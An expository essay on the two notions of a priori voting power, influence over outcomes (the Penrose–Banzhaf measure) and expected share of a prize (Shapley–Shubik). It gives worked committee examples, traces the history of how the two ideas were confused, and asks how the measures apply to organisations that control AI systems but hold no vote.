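# Influence over outcomes and share of the prize: two ways to measure voting power, and which one fits AI-holders

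## Two meanings of power in a vote

Voting power is the power that a person or organisation has because of the votes it holds and the rule for counting them. Measuring it matters most where members hold unequal numbers of votes, as states do in the International Monetary Fund and shareholders do in a company, because a member's number of votes is a poor guide to its power. Mathematicians, lawyers and political scientists have measured voting power since the 1940s, but for much of that time they used the phrase both for a voter's chance of changing a decision and for the share of the prize that the voter can expect from it.

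Suppose a committee has three members. A holds 3 votes, B and C hold 2 each, and a proposal needs at least 5 votes to pass. A's power could mean how often A can change the result. If the members who pass a proposal can also divide a budget of 120 among themselves, A's power could instead mean how much of that money A should expect to receive. Both measures depend on the same three vote counts and threshold, but the first is a probability and the second is a sum of money. There is no general reason for A's lead over B to be equally large in both.

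### The committee and its vocabulary

The committee is a simple voting game, which consists of a list of voters and a rule that fixes which groups of them can pass a proposal. Each voter votes yes or no. The political scientist Dan Felsenthal and the mathematician Moshé Machover put three conditions on such a rule in *A Priori Voting Power* (2003). A proposal that everyone supports must pass, a proposal that everyone opposes must fail, and a voter's switch from no to yes must never make a passing proposal fail. The most common kind of rule gives each voter a weight, or number of votes, and sets a quota, the total weight the yes side must reach. The committee's quota is 5.

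A winning coalition is a group of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. The committee has three: A with B, A with C, and all three members together. B and C have only 4 votes between them, so they can't pass a proposal without A, and A can't pass one alone. A and B form a winning coalition even if they have never spoken and just happen to like the same proposal, though the term, which comes from game theory, suggests a pact.

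A swing is a division of votes in which one voter could change the result by voting the other way. If A votes yes and C votes no, B has a swing, because the proposal has 3 votes without B and 5 with B. If A and C both vote yes, B has no swing, because the proposal passes whatever B does. If the members instead join the yes side one at a time, the pivot is the voter who turns a losing group into a winning one. In the order B, A, C, the pivot is A, who raises the total from 2 to 5. In the order A, B, C, the pivot is B. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) explains that the two best-known indices of voting power differ in which of these they use. The Banzhaf index depends on swings, and the Shapley–Shubik index depends on the orders in which each voter is pivotal.

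A voter who never has a swing is a dummy. The committee has no dummy, but if A held 5 votes instead of 3 and the quota stayed at 5, A would decide everything and B and C would be dummies, even with 2 votes each. Luxembourg was a dummy from 1958 to 1972 in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, Luxembourg had 1, and the quota was 12. Because the other five members all had even numbers of votes, their yes votes could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the outcome.

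Felsenthal and Machover point out that Luxembourg, whose vote made no difference, still got its way in 32 of the 64 possible divisions. Any such country will be on the winning side half the time if every division is counted equally. Getting the outcome one wants, whether or not one caused it, is called success, and it is easy to mistake for power.

All these terms describe only the voting rule. Suppose that B and C are allies who always vote the same way. Nothing can then pass unless A and the pair agree, so the pair can block whatever A wants, which neither B nor C can do alone. An a priori measurement deliberately ignores such alliances and what the voters want. Felsenthal and Machover compare equality of a priori power to equality before the law. The governments that gave the four largest members of the European Union 10 votes each in 1995 made those members equal under the rule without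 making them equal in diplomatic skill. A priori power is the right thing to measure when designing a constitution. It is at best a starting point for predicting what known voters will do about a known bill, and Felsenthal and Machover do not claim otherwise.

### Influence and prize

I-power (I for influence) is a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes or fails. P-power (P for prize) is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side.

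I-power and P-power differ in what they treat as the outcome of a vote. For I-power, the outcome is passage or defeat. The committee builds the bridge or it does not, and all three members live with the result however they voted. For P-power, the real outcome is the division of the purse among the victors, and passage is only the means to it. Felsenthal and Machover describe passage, on this view, as "merely the ostensible and proximate outcome". When the committee has its budget of 120 to hand out, B cares less about whether a proposal passes than about whether B is in the coalition that passes it, and on what terms.

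Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* gives an example in which the two kinds of power differ. Two committees have seven members each, with one vote per member, but one committee requires unanimity and the other requires four votes. Members within each committee are interchangeable, so they can all expect the same share of any prize. A member who moved from one committee to the other would therefore have the same P-power but a different amount of influence. Under unanimity, a member can change the result only when all six colleagues vote yes. Under majority rule, a member can change it whenever the other six split three against three, which can happen in 20 ways.

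The example also shows that the two measures are different kinds of quantity. P-power is purely relative, because it is a fraction of a prize whose size is set outside the voting rule. I-power is a probability, which is meaningful for a single voter without any comparison to the others.

Measuring power a priori, from the voting rule alone, requires different assumptions for I-power and P-power. For I-power, one assumes that every possible division of the votes is equally likely. For P-power, one assumes that each voter wants only the largest possible share of the prize and has no bargaining strength except what the rule provides.

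### How one phrase came to cover both

In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace the oldest scientific treatment of voting power they could find to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist trained in mathematics. In 1946, when the United Nations was newly founded, Penrose asked how much power each country should have in a world assembly. He assumed that the other voters vote at random, and measured a voter's power by how far that voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He also stated that this excess is half the probability that the voter is decisive. Hardly anyone who worked on voting noticed his argument, which uses only probability and does not involve payoffs or bargaining.

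Eight years later, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik started instead from cooperative games, in which players may make binding agreements and share their winnings. Shapley had just published a method for estimating what each player can expect to take away from such a game. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied the method to legislatures. They treated the prize as belonging to the winning coalition and a voter's power as the voter's expected share of it. Yet they opened the paper by asking how far a voting system protects minority interests, and whether there is a consistent test of "fair representation". Those questions are not obviously about dividing a prize, and a reader in 1954 had little reason to suspect that the new index measured something narrower.

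Shapley and Shubik also claimed that any other scheme for assigning power would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover say this is false, because the proof behind it covers cooperative games in general and does not carry over to simple voting games taken by themselves. Penrose had already devised a different scheme, which was a counterexample of sorts, but it had gone unread.

Two Americans later arrived at Penrose's idea without knowing of his work. The lawyer John Banzhaf was following the Supreme Court's rulings on equal votes, and in 1965 he counted the combinations of votes in which a given legislator could change the result. The sociologist James Coleman distinguished a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968), which circulated before its publication in 1971. Both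 men meant influence over whether a proposal passes, and Coleman objected to treating power as a share of a prize because most collective decisions leave the winners nothing to divide.

His objection had little effect, in large part because of the order in which the work appeared. Most scholars thought the field began with the 1954 paper, so they treated it as a branch of cooperative game theory and saw the second index as another estimate of the same quantity. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) lists the beliefs that followed, among them that Banzhaf's index is just the Shapley–Shubik index with the order of joining left out. The similarity of the formulas probably added to the confusion, and so did Banzhaf. He had rejected the Shapley–Shubik index in 1965 for importing "expected winnings" into lawmaking, but a year later he described his own measure as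 substantially in accord with the accepted one.

Banzhaf's followers divided each voter's figure by the total for all voters, which probably did as much damage as any of this. The results added up to 1, so people read them as shares. Coleman's two measures both turn into the Banzhaf index when they are divided in the same way, and readers concluded that he had only repeated Banzhaf. In 1980 the philosopher Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as a gimmick and then proposed his own measure, which Machover observes is exactly Penrose's original.

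Felsenthal and Machover made the same mistake. In 1995 they tested the indices against conditions that any sensible measure of power ought to meet, and the Banzhaf index failed. In one case, a voter with 6 of 16 votes, under a quota of 11, takes over another member's single vote, and the voter's Banzhaf index goes down. They reasoned that nobody can lose power by gaining a vote, so they rejected the Banzhaf index and declared the Shapley–Shubik index the only reasonable one.

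Three years later, working with the mathematician William Zwicker, they found a plausible condition that the Shapley–Shubik index fails and Banzhaf's approach satisfies. Fara and Miller write in *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Felsenthal, that both leading indices now seemed defective, and that this made the two men wonder whether their vague idea of voting power "conceals more than one precise idea". The 1998 paper with Zwicker named the two ideas I-power and P-power. The distinction also explained the 1995 problem. The voter who takes over the extra vote has a swing more often than before, but the index falls because the total for all voters rises proportionally faster. That fall would be a loss of power only if the index measured a share of a fixed prize.

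People still confused the two notions after they had been named. In 1999 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis asked why the Mediterranean governments of the European Union would ever vote as a bloc, given that their combined Banzhaf index would shrink if they did. That is a good question if power means a share of a prize. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the calculation concerned influence, and that the bloc's chance of having a swing would be greater than the sum of the four countries' separate chances, though that sum has no clear meaning anyway. The bloc would have no reason to mind if other countries gained influence as well.

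Most of this history comes from Felsenthal and Machover, who favor I-power. They consider it well founded and doubt that anyone can make P-power fully coherent. Readers can accept their distinction without sharing that doubt. Their account of the confusion is credible because Machover counts the two of them "among the sinners" who fell into it.

### Someone with no vote at all

An AI-holder is a person or organisation that owns or controls highly capable AI systems, such as a company that trains and runs them or a government agency that controls them. AI-holders have a large stake in decisions in which they may have no vote, such as whether a legislature requires licences or a town council allows a data centre to be built.

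If such a company comes before the committee of three, it has no votes, so it never has a swing and is never the pivot. Adding it to the list of voters with a weight of zero would make it a dummy. A calculation from the rule alone therefore gives the company zero, whether it measures influence or expected share. This result may be badly wrong for two unrelated reasons.

The company may have money at stake. Felsenthal and Machover imagine an outsider who will gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if the council blocks it. A council member offers to sell the outsider a vote. The outsider would be buying influence over whether the bill passes, because of a stake that is not part of the voting rule. The company may also change votes without buying any, by persuading A or by supplying the system B relies on for advice. It would then have influenced the decision even if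 it made no money from it.

Profit does not show influence either. Suppose A and B vote to spend the 120 on computing, and the company wins the contract without having done anything to bring about the vote. It gained from the decision but did not influence it. Its gain also doesn't count as P-power unless we can show that the company was a party to dividing the prize, because P-power is a share in a prize that the winning side divides. Someone who says that AI-holders have power over this committee could mean that they change what it decides or that they collect part of what it hands out. The company's accounts would be evidence only about the money it received.

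## Deciding which notion a question calls for

Anyone measuring voting power must first choose between I-power and P-power, and the voting rule does not determine which one to use. The same three members, with the same votes and quota, may vote on both a smoking ban and a grants budget. The two votes differ in what passing the proposal does and for whom.

### Who receives what the vote produces

A good first question is what a member who voted no gets if the proposal passes anyway. If a council bans the dumping of waste in a river, a member who opposed the ban has to obey it and gets the cleaner water, just like the members who supported it. Economists call such an outcome a public good, or a public bad for the people it harms. If the council instead gives grants only to the districts whose members voted yes, the opponent gets nothing. The grants give members a reason to be on the winning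 side whatever they think of the proposal, and P-power makes sense only where members have such a reason. The ban gives them none, so it calls for I-power.

A question can involve large sums without being about P-power. A ban may cost one member's factory a million and save another member's fishery five million, but if it passes, the factory loses its million whichever way its owner voted. Machover points out that such payoffs affect how people vote, but they vary from voter to voter and from bill to bill, and the voting rule contains no information about them.

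Coleman's 1971 objection to the Shapley–Shubik index rests on this difference. The index comes from Shapley's method for cooperative games, which treats a player's power as the player's expected winnings. Applied to a voting body, the method sets the total winnings at 1 and awards all of it to any coalition large enough to pass an action. Coleman replied that a voting body usually has no such winnings. Its usual problem is "controlling the action of the collectivity", which means determining whether it will pass a bill. The action has its own consequences, good for some people and bad for others, and the winners cannot redistribute them among themselves. For example, a majority that lowers the speed limit can't reserve the safer roads for the people who voted for it.

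Coleman allowed an exception for party conventions that nominate a candidate, because the delegations that back the winner can expect a share of the spoils, but he thought the case unusual. Shapley had taken nearly the opposite view, that in voting games "the acquisition of power is the payoff", and had offered the United Nations Security Council as an example. Felsenthal and Machover answer that a Security Council decision can help or harm all the members, and others besides, and that the gains and losses need not add up to a constant. They are surely right about the Security Council, since a resolution that imposes sanctions does not give the countries that voted for it a prize to divide.

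### Whether the members can divide a fixed sum

P-power may not apply even when only the winners receive the benefit. It is an expected fraction of a total, so the total has to be the same whichever coalition wins, and the winners must be able to divide it in any proportions they like. A fund of 120 meets both conditions, but a tax break that every supporter enjoys in full does not, because one more supporter takes nothing away from the rest. Machover makes this argument against Manfred Holler's public good index, asking what the members would then have to bargain about.

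Some voting rules also make a fixed prize impossible. Napel (2017) notes in *Voting Power* that a minority can set up a commission of inquiry in some parliaments, so two groups with no member in common can both be winning coalitions. If each could award itself the fund of 120, the awards would total 240. Measuring a member's influence over whether the inquiry takes place doesn't raise this problem.

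P-power also requires that a coalition's members can agree before the vote on how to divide the prize, and can hold one another to that agreement. In a secret ballot nobody can check who kept the agreement or who has earned a share, so Felsenthal and Machover conclude that P-power does not apply there. I-power needs no agreement, so secrecy does not affect it.

Their conclusion about secret ballots needs a small qualification. If a bill passes under a unanimity rule, everyone must have voted yes, so the secret ballot hides nobody's vote. Under other rules, an outsider can still promise a member money if the bill passes, which gives the member a reason to support it even though nobody will see the vote. But if the bill passes, the member is paid even after voting no, so the payment may change the result without being a prize for the winning side.

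### Committees that can change the proposal and committees that cannot

Members who are free to talk may still have nothing to bargain over if somebody else wrote the proposal and they cannot change it. *Voting power*, by the economists Laruelle and Valenciano, therefore separates two kinds of committee. A take-it-or-leave-it committee can only accept or reject a series of independent proposals from an outside agency. The proposals have to be independent because members could otherwise bargain by trading a vote on one for a vote on another. Shareholders voting on a takeover bid they cannot amend are a committee of this kind. A bargaining committee may adjust the proposal in search of an agreement that all its members accept, as party leaders do when they negotiate a budget before voting on it.

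P-power has no place in a take-it-or-leave-it committee, since no member can offer another a better share. Not every bargaining committee calls for P-power either. *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) models a committee that looks for an agreement that includes everyone, even members whose votes it does not need. The voting rule matters because a member needs the backing of a winning coalition to make the proposal. The members could be bargaining over how strict a ban should be, with no money to divide.

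Laruelle and Valenciano also question using I-power when members can only accept or reject a proposal. They think the central issue for such voters is success, the chance of being on the winning side, rather than the chance of being decisive. A member who can neither amend the proposal nor trade a vote will vote the same way whether or not that vote is decisive. Their point is fair if the question is how content members will be with the results, but less persuasive if the question is what a vote is worth, since Luxembourg had success without influence. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes a decisive voter as having a menu of two outcomes and any other voter as having a menu of one. Success and influence rank the members of a committee in the same order as long as every division is equally likely. Napel warns that this link depends on voters having no common biases and not following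 one another, so anyone using data on real votes has to distinguish the two.

A committee that can only accept or reject proposals may still influence what is proposed. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) models one person making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a large group. In many circumstances, a unanimity rule leaves the voters better off because it induces the proposer to make a more attractive offer. Counting swings would miss this advantage, since each member is decisive less often under unanimity. I-power covers only the vote on the proposal as submitted, so anyone who suspects that the proposer is tailoring it to the voting rule has to study that separately.

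### Motives, and what kind of number the question needs

Felsenthal and Machover also distinguish the two notions by motive. I-power assumes that voters judge each bill on its merits, whereas P-power assumes that they want a payout. Motives are harder to observe than budgets and ballot rules, which is a reason to consider them late. The strongest evidence of a payout motive would be a member whose vote changes when that member's share changes and the rest of the proposal stays the same. But this motive isn't enough to make P-power the right notion, because some votes, such as one on a speed limit, offer no prize to divide.

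The choice also depends on whether the question needs an absolute amount of power or only a comparison between members. The interchangeable members of a committee may want to know whether moving from unanimity to majority rule would give each of them more power. Their P-power would be the same under both rules, as with the committees of seven, but their I-power can differ. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that with three members, each one's chance of being decisive would rise from 1/4 to 1/2.

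Any purely relative measure can miss differences in how much influence voters have over outcomes. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) proposes a score for how concentrated power is, and nine voters get the same score whether a decision needs all nine votes or only five. The paper treats a rule's "decisiveness" as a separate problem that still lacks a formal measure.

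If a question only requires comparing members under a single rule, either notion can be used, but a member's share of the influence doesn't measure its share of the prize.

### A ban, a fund and a law that does both

Power over the river ban is easy to classify as I-power. The ban binds supporters and opponents alike, it creates no purse to divide, and the members can vote on it in secret without first making a deal. If they may also negotiate how strict the ban should be, the chance of deciding whether it passes covers only part of what they can do, and P-power does not cover the rest.

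Now suppose the council has a fixed fund of 120, which any coalition with enough votes can divide among its own members as it likes, leaving opponents with nothing. The ballot is open, and members can bind themselves to a division in advance. If they care about little besides the money, P-power is the right measure. A small change in the arrangements would alter this. For example, if a statute already divided the fund by population, the council would vote only on whether to release it, and a member's share would not depend on joining the winning side.

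A law that both sets a policy for everyone and creates a prize for its supporters needs two measurements. Suppose a council has four regions, three with one vote each and one with none, and a law needs three votes to pass. The law would ban a pesticide in all four regions and create a fund of 120 for the regions that vote for it to divide. The test for each clause is what a region that voted no would get from it if the law passed. The ban would apply to that region too, so it belongs in the I-power measurement. The region would get no share of the fund, so the fund belongs in the P-power measurement, provided that the sum is fixed and the regions can make binding deals. If a levy on all four regions pays for the fund, the levy belongs in the I-power measurement, because every region pays it however it voted.

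For the ban, a voting region has a swing only when the other two both vote yes, which happens in one of the four combinations of their votes, so its I-power is 1/4. For the fund, the three voting regions are interchangeable, so each can expect 40.

Suppose the council then gives the fourth region a vote and leaves the quota at three. Each region now has a swing when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which happens in three of eight combinations, so its I-power rises to 3/8. Its expected share of the fund falls to 30, because four interchangeable regions now compete for the same 120. Felsenthal and Machover use these two voting rules to show that a voter can gain absolute power while losing relative power. Under the mixed law, each of the three original regions gains influence over the ban and loses 10 in expected money. Averaging the two results would be meaningless because they concern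 different things. Whether the change is worth having depends on how much the region cares about pesticides, which no index measures.

The two calculations make incompatible assumptions about the same ballot. One assumes that the regions judge the ban on its merits, and the other that they vote for money. Each result describes what the voting rule would give a region if only the ban, or only the fund, were at stake, so neither is a forecast of how the regions will vote on the combined law. Separate votes on the ban and the fund, if the council can hold them, would remove much of this difficulty.

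### The objection that pure cases hardly exist

A critic might reply that nearly all real decisions are mixed. President Lyndon Johnson won the support of Charles Halleck, a Republican congressman from Indiana, for the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by offering a NASA research facility at Purdue University. If even that law came with a local prize, it is hard to think of a major bill that would not. The critic could add that the conditions for P-power fail more often than its users admit. Many bodies vote in secret. Where votes are open, the prize often has no fixed size, because a leader who is two votes short can add local spending until the bill passes. Felsenthal and Machover think the idea of a private prize for the winners makes no sense in "many, perhaps most" decisions.

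Much of this is correct, but it counts mainly against P-power. Every bill either passes or fails, so I-power always applies to a mixed decision, while P-power applies only if the decision includes a purse that meets the conditions. Halleck's research facility was a trade for his support, not a share of such a purse. I-power is the sensible default, and anyone who reports P-power should identify the prize, its size and the agreement that would divide it.

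The best defense of the distinction is that it doesn't require pure cases. Laruelle and Valenciano acknowledge that the same committee often acts in both ways at different times, and they offer their two types as benchmarks for understanding the mixtures. When a decision is mixed, we can still measure power in a part of it that fits one type, as with the pesticide law.

Laruelle and Valenciano's 2005 model also covers cases where the prize varies in size. It starts from all the agreements a committee could reach and selects the one that maximises the product of the members' gains over having no agreement, after raising each gain to the power of that member's bargaining weight. The weights come from the voting rule. If the members are dividing a fixed sum and value money in proportion to its amount, each member's share equals the member's weight, so P-power is a special case. In other cases,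 a larger weight makes the agreement more favourable to a member but does not determine a percentage share. Several indices could supply the weights, and Laruelle and Valenciano need an extra condition to single out the Shapley–Shubik index. Bargaining power can therefore still apply without a fixed prize, but predicting payoffs from it requires knowing which agreements are possible and what each is worth to every member, and the voting rule does not specify either.

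## Calculating influence over the outcome

A body of n voters can split into yes and no votes in 2ⁿ ways. An a priori calculation treats all of these divisions as equally likely, as if every voter tossed a fair coin. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a voter's I-power, usually written ψ (psi), is the fraction of these divisions in which that voter has a swing.

### Counting by hand

The committee in which A has 3 votes, B and C have 2 each, and the quota is 5 has eight possible divisions.

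| A | B | C | Yes votes | Result | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 7 | passes | A |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | passes | A, B |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | passes | A, C |
| yes | no | no | 3 | fails | B, C |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | fails | A |
| no | yes | no | 2 | fails | A |
| no | no | yes | 2 | fails | A |
| no | no | no | 0 | fails | nobody |

A has a swing in six of the eight divisions, and B and C each have a swing in two, so their measures are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

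There is a shorter way to get the same numbers. Whether A has a swing depends only on how B and C vote, so it is enough to list the ways in which the other n − 1 votes can fall. If s of those ways give the voter a swing, then

ψ = s / 2ⁿ⁻¹

For A, s is 3, because A has a swing unless B and C both vote no. For B, s is 1, because B has a swing only when A votes yes and C votes no. Published figures sometimes differ by a factor of two because authors follow different conventions. Penrose's 1946 figure, for example, was half of ψ.

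The Banzhaf index divides each member's measure by the total for all members. The total here is 5/4, so the index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. A has 60% of the index with only 43% of the votes. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) works through a committee in which the largest member has half the votes, the other two have a quarter each, and the quota is 60%. The vote shares differ from those here, but the same coalitions win, so the measures and the index are the same.

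### Penrose's theorem

Penrose found that the outcome matches a voter's own vote with probability (1 + ψ)/2.

The theorem holds because the outcome always matches a voter's vote when the voter has a swing, which happens with probability ψ. When the voter has no swing, the others have already settled the outcome, and a voter who tosses a fair coin will agree with them half the time. The probability that the outcome matches the voter's vote is therefore ψ + (1 − ψ)/2, which equals (1 + ψ)/2. This gives 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B. The table shows the same result for A, which gets its way in every division except the one in which it votes yes alone.

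The theorem also works in reverse. For the 1958 Council of Ministers, Felsenthal and Machover count 42 divisions out of 64 in which France got its way and 38 in which Belgium did. Doubling each success rate and subtracting 1 gives measures of 5/16 for France and 3/16 for Belgium. Luxembourg's success rate of one half gives zero, as it should for a dummy.

This shortcut fails if the votes lean one way. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a committee in which 90% of the members vote yes. Those members are satisfied with the result, but no single member of the committee could have changed it.

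### Why the absolute measure comes first

In Machover's two committees of seven, the other six members can vote in 64 ways, so each member's ψ is 1/64 under unanimity and 20/64, or 5/16, under simple majority. The Banzhaf index is 1/7 in both committees. Machover compares them to two populations with the same relative distribution of wealth, one much richer than the other. One can calculate the index from the members' values of ψ, but not those values from the index alone.

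The lost information matters for explaining why a body chose one rule over another. European Union governments kept unanimity for some subjects and accepted majority voting for others. Koenig and Braeuninger (1997) point out that studies of relative decisiveness cannot account for that choice. When membership changes, a member's index can also rise even though its influence falls. Ireland's index rose when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that all ten existing members lost influence, with Ireland losing less than most.

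Voters do not always want a larger ψ. Machover notes that someone who expects to be at odds with the other members, a condition he calls "the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome", will prefer unanimity. Coleman's two measures show why. His power to prevent action is the probability that a member has a swing, given that the proposal passes, and his power to initiate action is the same probability, given that it fails. In a committee of seven, the first is 1 and the second is only 1/127 under unanimity, while both are 5/16 under simple majority. ψ is the harmonic mean of the two (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals), so a member with a veto but almost no ability to get anything passed has a low ψ.

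In the committee of three, A's power to prevent action is 1 and its power to initiate action is 3/5. B's figures are 1/3 and 1/5. When blocking a decision and bringing one about have very different consequences, reporting these two numbers is better than reporting ψ alone.

### Adding up members' values

The measures of A, B and C add up to 5/4, which can't be a probability. The sum exceeds 1 because swings overlap. When A and B vote yes and C votes no, A and B could each change the result, so the sum counts that division twice.

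Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, interpret the sum as the average number of swings per division. The table has ten swings in eight divisions, an average of 1.25. This average does not measure the influence the members would have if they acted together. A group that agrees always to vote together becomes a single voter in a new voting game, so its influence has to be calculated from a new count of swings.

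A bloc's measure may be lower or higher than the sum of its members' measures. In the 1958 Council, the measures of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the three had voted as a bloc with 10 votes, the bloc's measure would have been 0.75. The bloc would have needed 2 more votes to reach the quota of 12, so it would have had a swing whenever Italy or the Netherlands, or both, voted yes.

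The proposed Mediterranean bloc in the later, larger Council is an example of the opposite case. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) added the four countries' Banzhaf indices, which come to 0.322 (they printed 0.332), and compared the total with the bloc's index of 0.247. But on the absolute measure, Felsenthal and Machover put the bloc at 0.355 and the sum for the four separate countries at 0.325, though that sum is not strictly meaningful because the swings overlap.

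To decide whether to join, Greece needs to compare its own chance of changing the final result before and after the bloc forms. Neither of the comparisons above does this, because the 0.355 is the bloc's influence, and Greece could use it only after winning the argument inside the bloc.

Gelman makes this comparison for nine voters deciding by majority. With no blocs, each voter is decisive with probability 0.273. Suppose three of them agree to cast all their votes for whatever the majority of the three prefers. Each member is then decisive with probability 0.391, which is the probability of being decisive within the bloc (1/2) times the probability that the bloc is decisive among the nine (50/64). Joining therefore increases the members' influence, but the six outsiders fall to 0.156 each, and the average for all nine falls to 0.234. If the outsiders respond by forming two blocs of their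 own, everyone ends up at 0.250, which is worse than having no blocs. With a fixed prize, the average share could not fall in this way, because the nine shares would always add up to the same total.

### Reading the rescaled index alone

A member can raise its index by giving up a vote. Turnovec and colleagues consider a five-member committee with weights 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 9. They suppose that the largest member permanently stops using one of its six votes and the quota stays the same.

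| | Largest member | Second member | Each small member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure with 6 votes in use | 9/16 | 7/16 | 1/16 |
| Measure with 5 votes in use | 8/16 | 8/16 | 0 |
| Index with 6 votes in use | 9/19 | 7/19 | 1/19 |
| Index with 5 votes in use | 8/16 | 8/16 | 0 |

With 6 votes, the largest member could pass a proposal with the three small members. With 5, that coalition is one vote short, so nothing can pass without the second member. The largest member loses one of its nine swings, and each small member loses its only swing. The total falls from 19 to 16, so the largest member's share rises from 47% to 50% even though its influence has fallen. Turnovec and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the relative index without the absolute measure, though they add that many published studies do.

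They also doubt whether "absolute power" is a clear idea, since it seems to imply that a committee has some total amount of power, and nobody knows what that is. The doubt about the total is fair, but it doesn't affect ψ for a single member, which is a probability whether or not the total means anything.

The index has had practical effects in New York State, where the highest court ruled in 1967 that a county board using weighted voting must match each representative's power, not just its votes, to population. Counties still choose weights by computer so that each town's share of the Banzhaf index is close to its share of the population. De Raaij and colleagues looked for weights that Ontario County could use for decisions requiring three quarters of the vote. The best-fitting weights they found gave the Town of Victor, which has 14.1% of the population, 26.5% of the votes. Any member with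 more than 25% can block every such decision alone. Victor's share of the index almost exactly matched its share of the population, yet the town had a veto that none of its neighbours had. Coleman's power to prevent action would have exposed the problem, because it equals 1 for any member with a veto.

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale at the International Monetary Fund. The United States held 17.5% of the votes, enough to veto decisions that need 85%, but the economist Dennis Leech calculated that its share of the Banzhaf index for those decisions was only 6.5%. He estimated that it would have needed 67.5% of the votes to raise that share to 17.5%.

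### A measure built from preferences

ψ treats every outcome as yes or no, although a voter may care about how far a result is from what it wanted. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed a measure in 1999 that takes this distance into account. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2002), in *The Strategic Power Index*, explain how it works. Each player has an ideal policy, which is a point in a space of possible policies, and there is an existing policy, the status quo. For each combination of ideal points and status quo, one works out what policy rational players would end up with under the decision procedure, and then how far it lies from each player's ideal. Averaging over all the combinations gives each player an expected distance. The measure compares this with the expected distance for a dummy, who has preferences but no say:

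strategic power = (dummy's distance − player's distance) / dummy's distance

A player who can dictate the result scores 1, and a player who does no better than the dummy scores 0. Comparing players to the dummy removes the part of their success due to luck.

Felsenthal and Machover proved that, under symmetric assumptions, this measure is ψ multiplied by a constant. They consider a vote between a proposal and the status quo in which each voter supports whichever is nearer to its ideal point. They draw the ideal points, the proposal and the status quo independently and at random from a symmetric space, such as a circle. Each voter is then equally likely to support either one, and the votes are independent, so they behave like fair coin tosses.

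Penrose's theorem does the rest. Let N be the average distance from a voter's ideal to the nearer of the two options and F the average distance to the farther one. The voter gets the nearer option with probability (1 + ψ)/2 and the farther one with probability (1 − ψ)/2, so its expected distance is

(1 + ψ)/2 × N + (1 − ψ)/2 × F

For a dummy, ψ is 0 and the expected distance is (N + F)/2. Putting both into the definition gives

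strategic power = ψ × (F − N)/(F + N)

The fraction depends only on the shape of the space. If there are just two possible policies, every voter's ideal is one of them, N is 0, and strategic power equals ψ exactly. In the committee of three, the outcome would differ from A's ideal one time in eight and from a dummy's ideal one time in two, so A's strategic power would be (1/2 − 1/8)/(1/2), which is again 3/4.

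Felsenthal and Machover regard this as a vindication of ψ, since people who set out to replace it had unintentionally generalised it. The result is impressive but limited. It covers a proposal drawn at random, whereas Steunenberg and his colleagues designed their measure for procedures in which somebody, such as the European Commission, chooses the proposal after considering what will pass. The result also depends on symmetry. On a line from left to right, the middle is closer on average to everything else, so even a uniform distribution of ideal points favours some positions over others.

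### Preferences and procedure

Garrett and Tsebelis object to applying power indices to the European Union. They argue that the indices either leave out what governments want or include it in ways that produce unstable results. They also argue that the indices cannot represent the strategy built into the Union's procedures, especially the power to set the agenda. A government with many swings may achieve little if the Commission never proposes anything that government likes.

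In reply to the first point, Felsenthal and Machover say that governments' preferences change too much to build a constitution around. Britain and Spain may be far apart on fishing and close on the next subject. They say that anyone studying actual influence should add preferences to the a priori model, to see how much of a government's influence comes from the voting rule and how much from its allies. On procedure, they answer that one can combine several bodies into a single, more complex voting game, in which a law might need the approval of the Commission, the Council and the Parliament.

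The reply about preferences is convincing, but the reply about procedure is only partly so. A combined voting game shows whose consent a law needs, but it leaves out the advantage of writing the text. A measure like Steunenberg's is better suited to measuring that advantage, though Nurmi argues in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices* that measures based on preferences can be just as misleading as the classic ones.

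In a second 1999 paper, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis add that treating all "states of the world" as equally likely makes the conclusions depend on how one divides the world into states. This is a serious problem for a space of policies, which one can divide in many ways. It is less serious for ψ, because the ballot fixes the list of cases. Three voters with two options each can vote in eight ways, however anyone describes them, though those eight may not be equally likely in practice.

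Pajala and Widgrén compared the a priori Banzhaf index for the Council with three variants that use empirical information. The averages of the variants converged towards the a priori index, which suggests that no fixed set of allies dominated the Council over time. But the differences for individual countries remained statistically significant even when all issues were taken together. The a priori index therefore seems to describe the Council as a whole reasonably well over the long run, but any particular member less reliably.

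### Real votes are not coin tosses

*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) points out that power indices depend on a statistical model of voting, even when their users present them as pure mathematics. The model behind ψ treats each vote as a fair coin toss, which leads to a testable prediction. With n voters, the percentage gap between the two sides should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so large elections should be much closer than small ones. The chance that one vote is decisive should also be proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the electorate would halve it.

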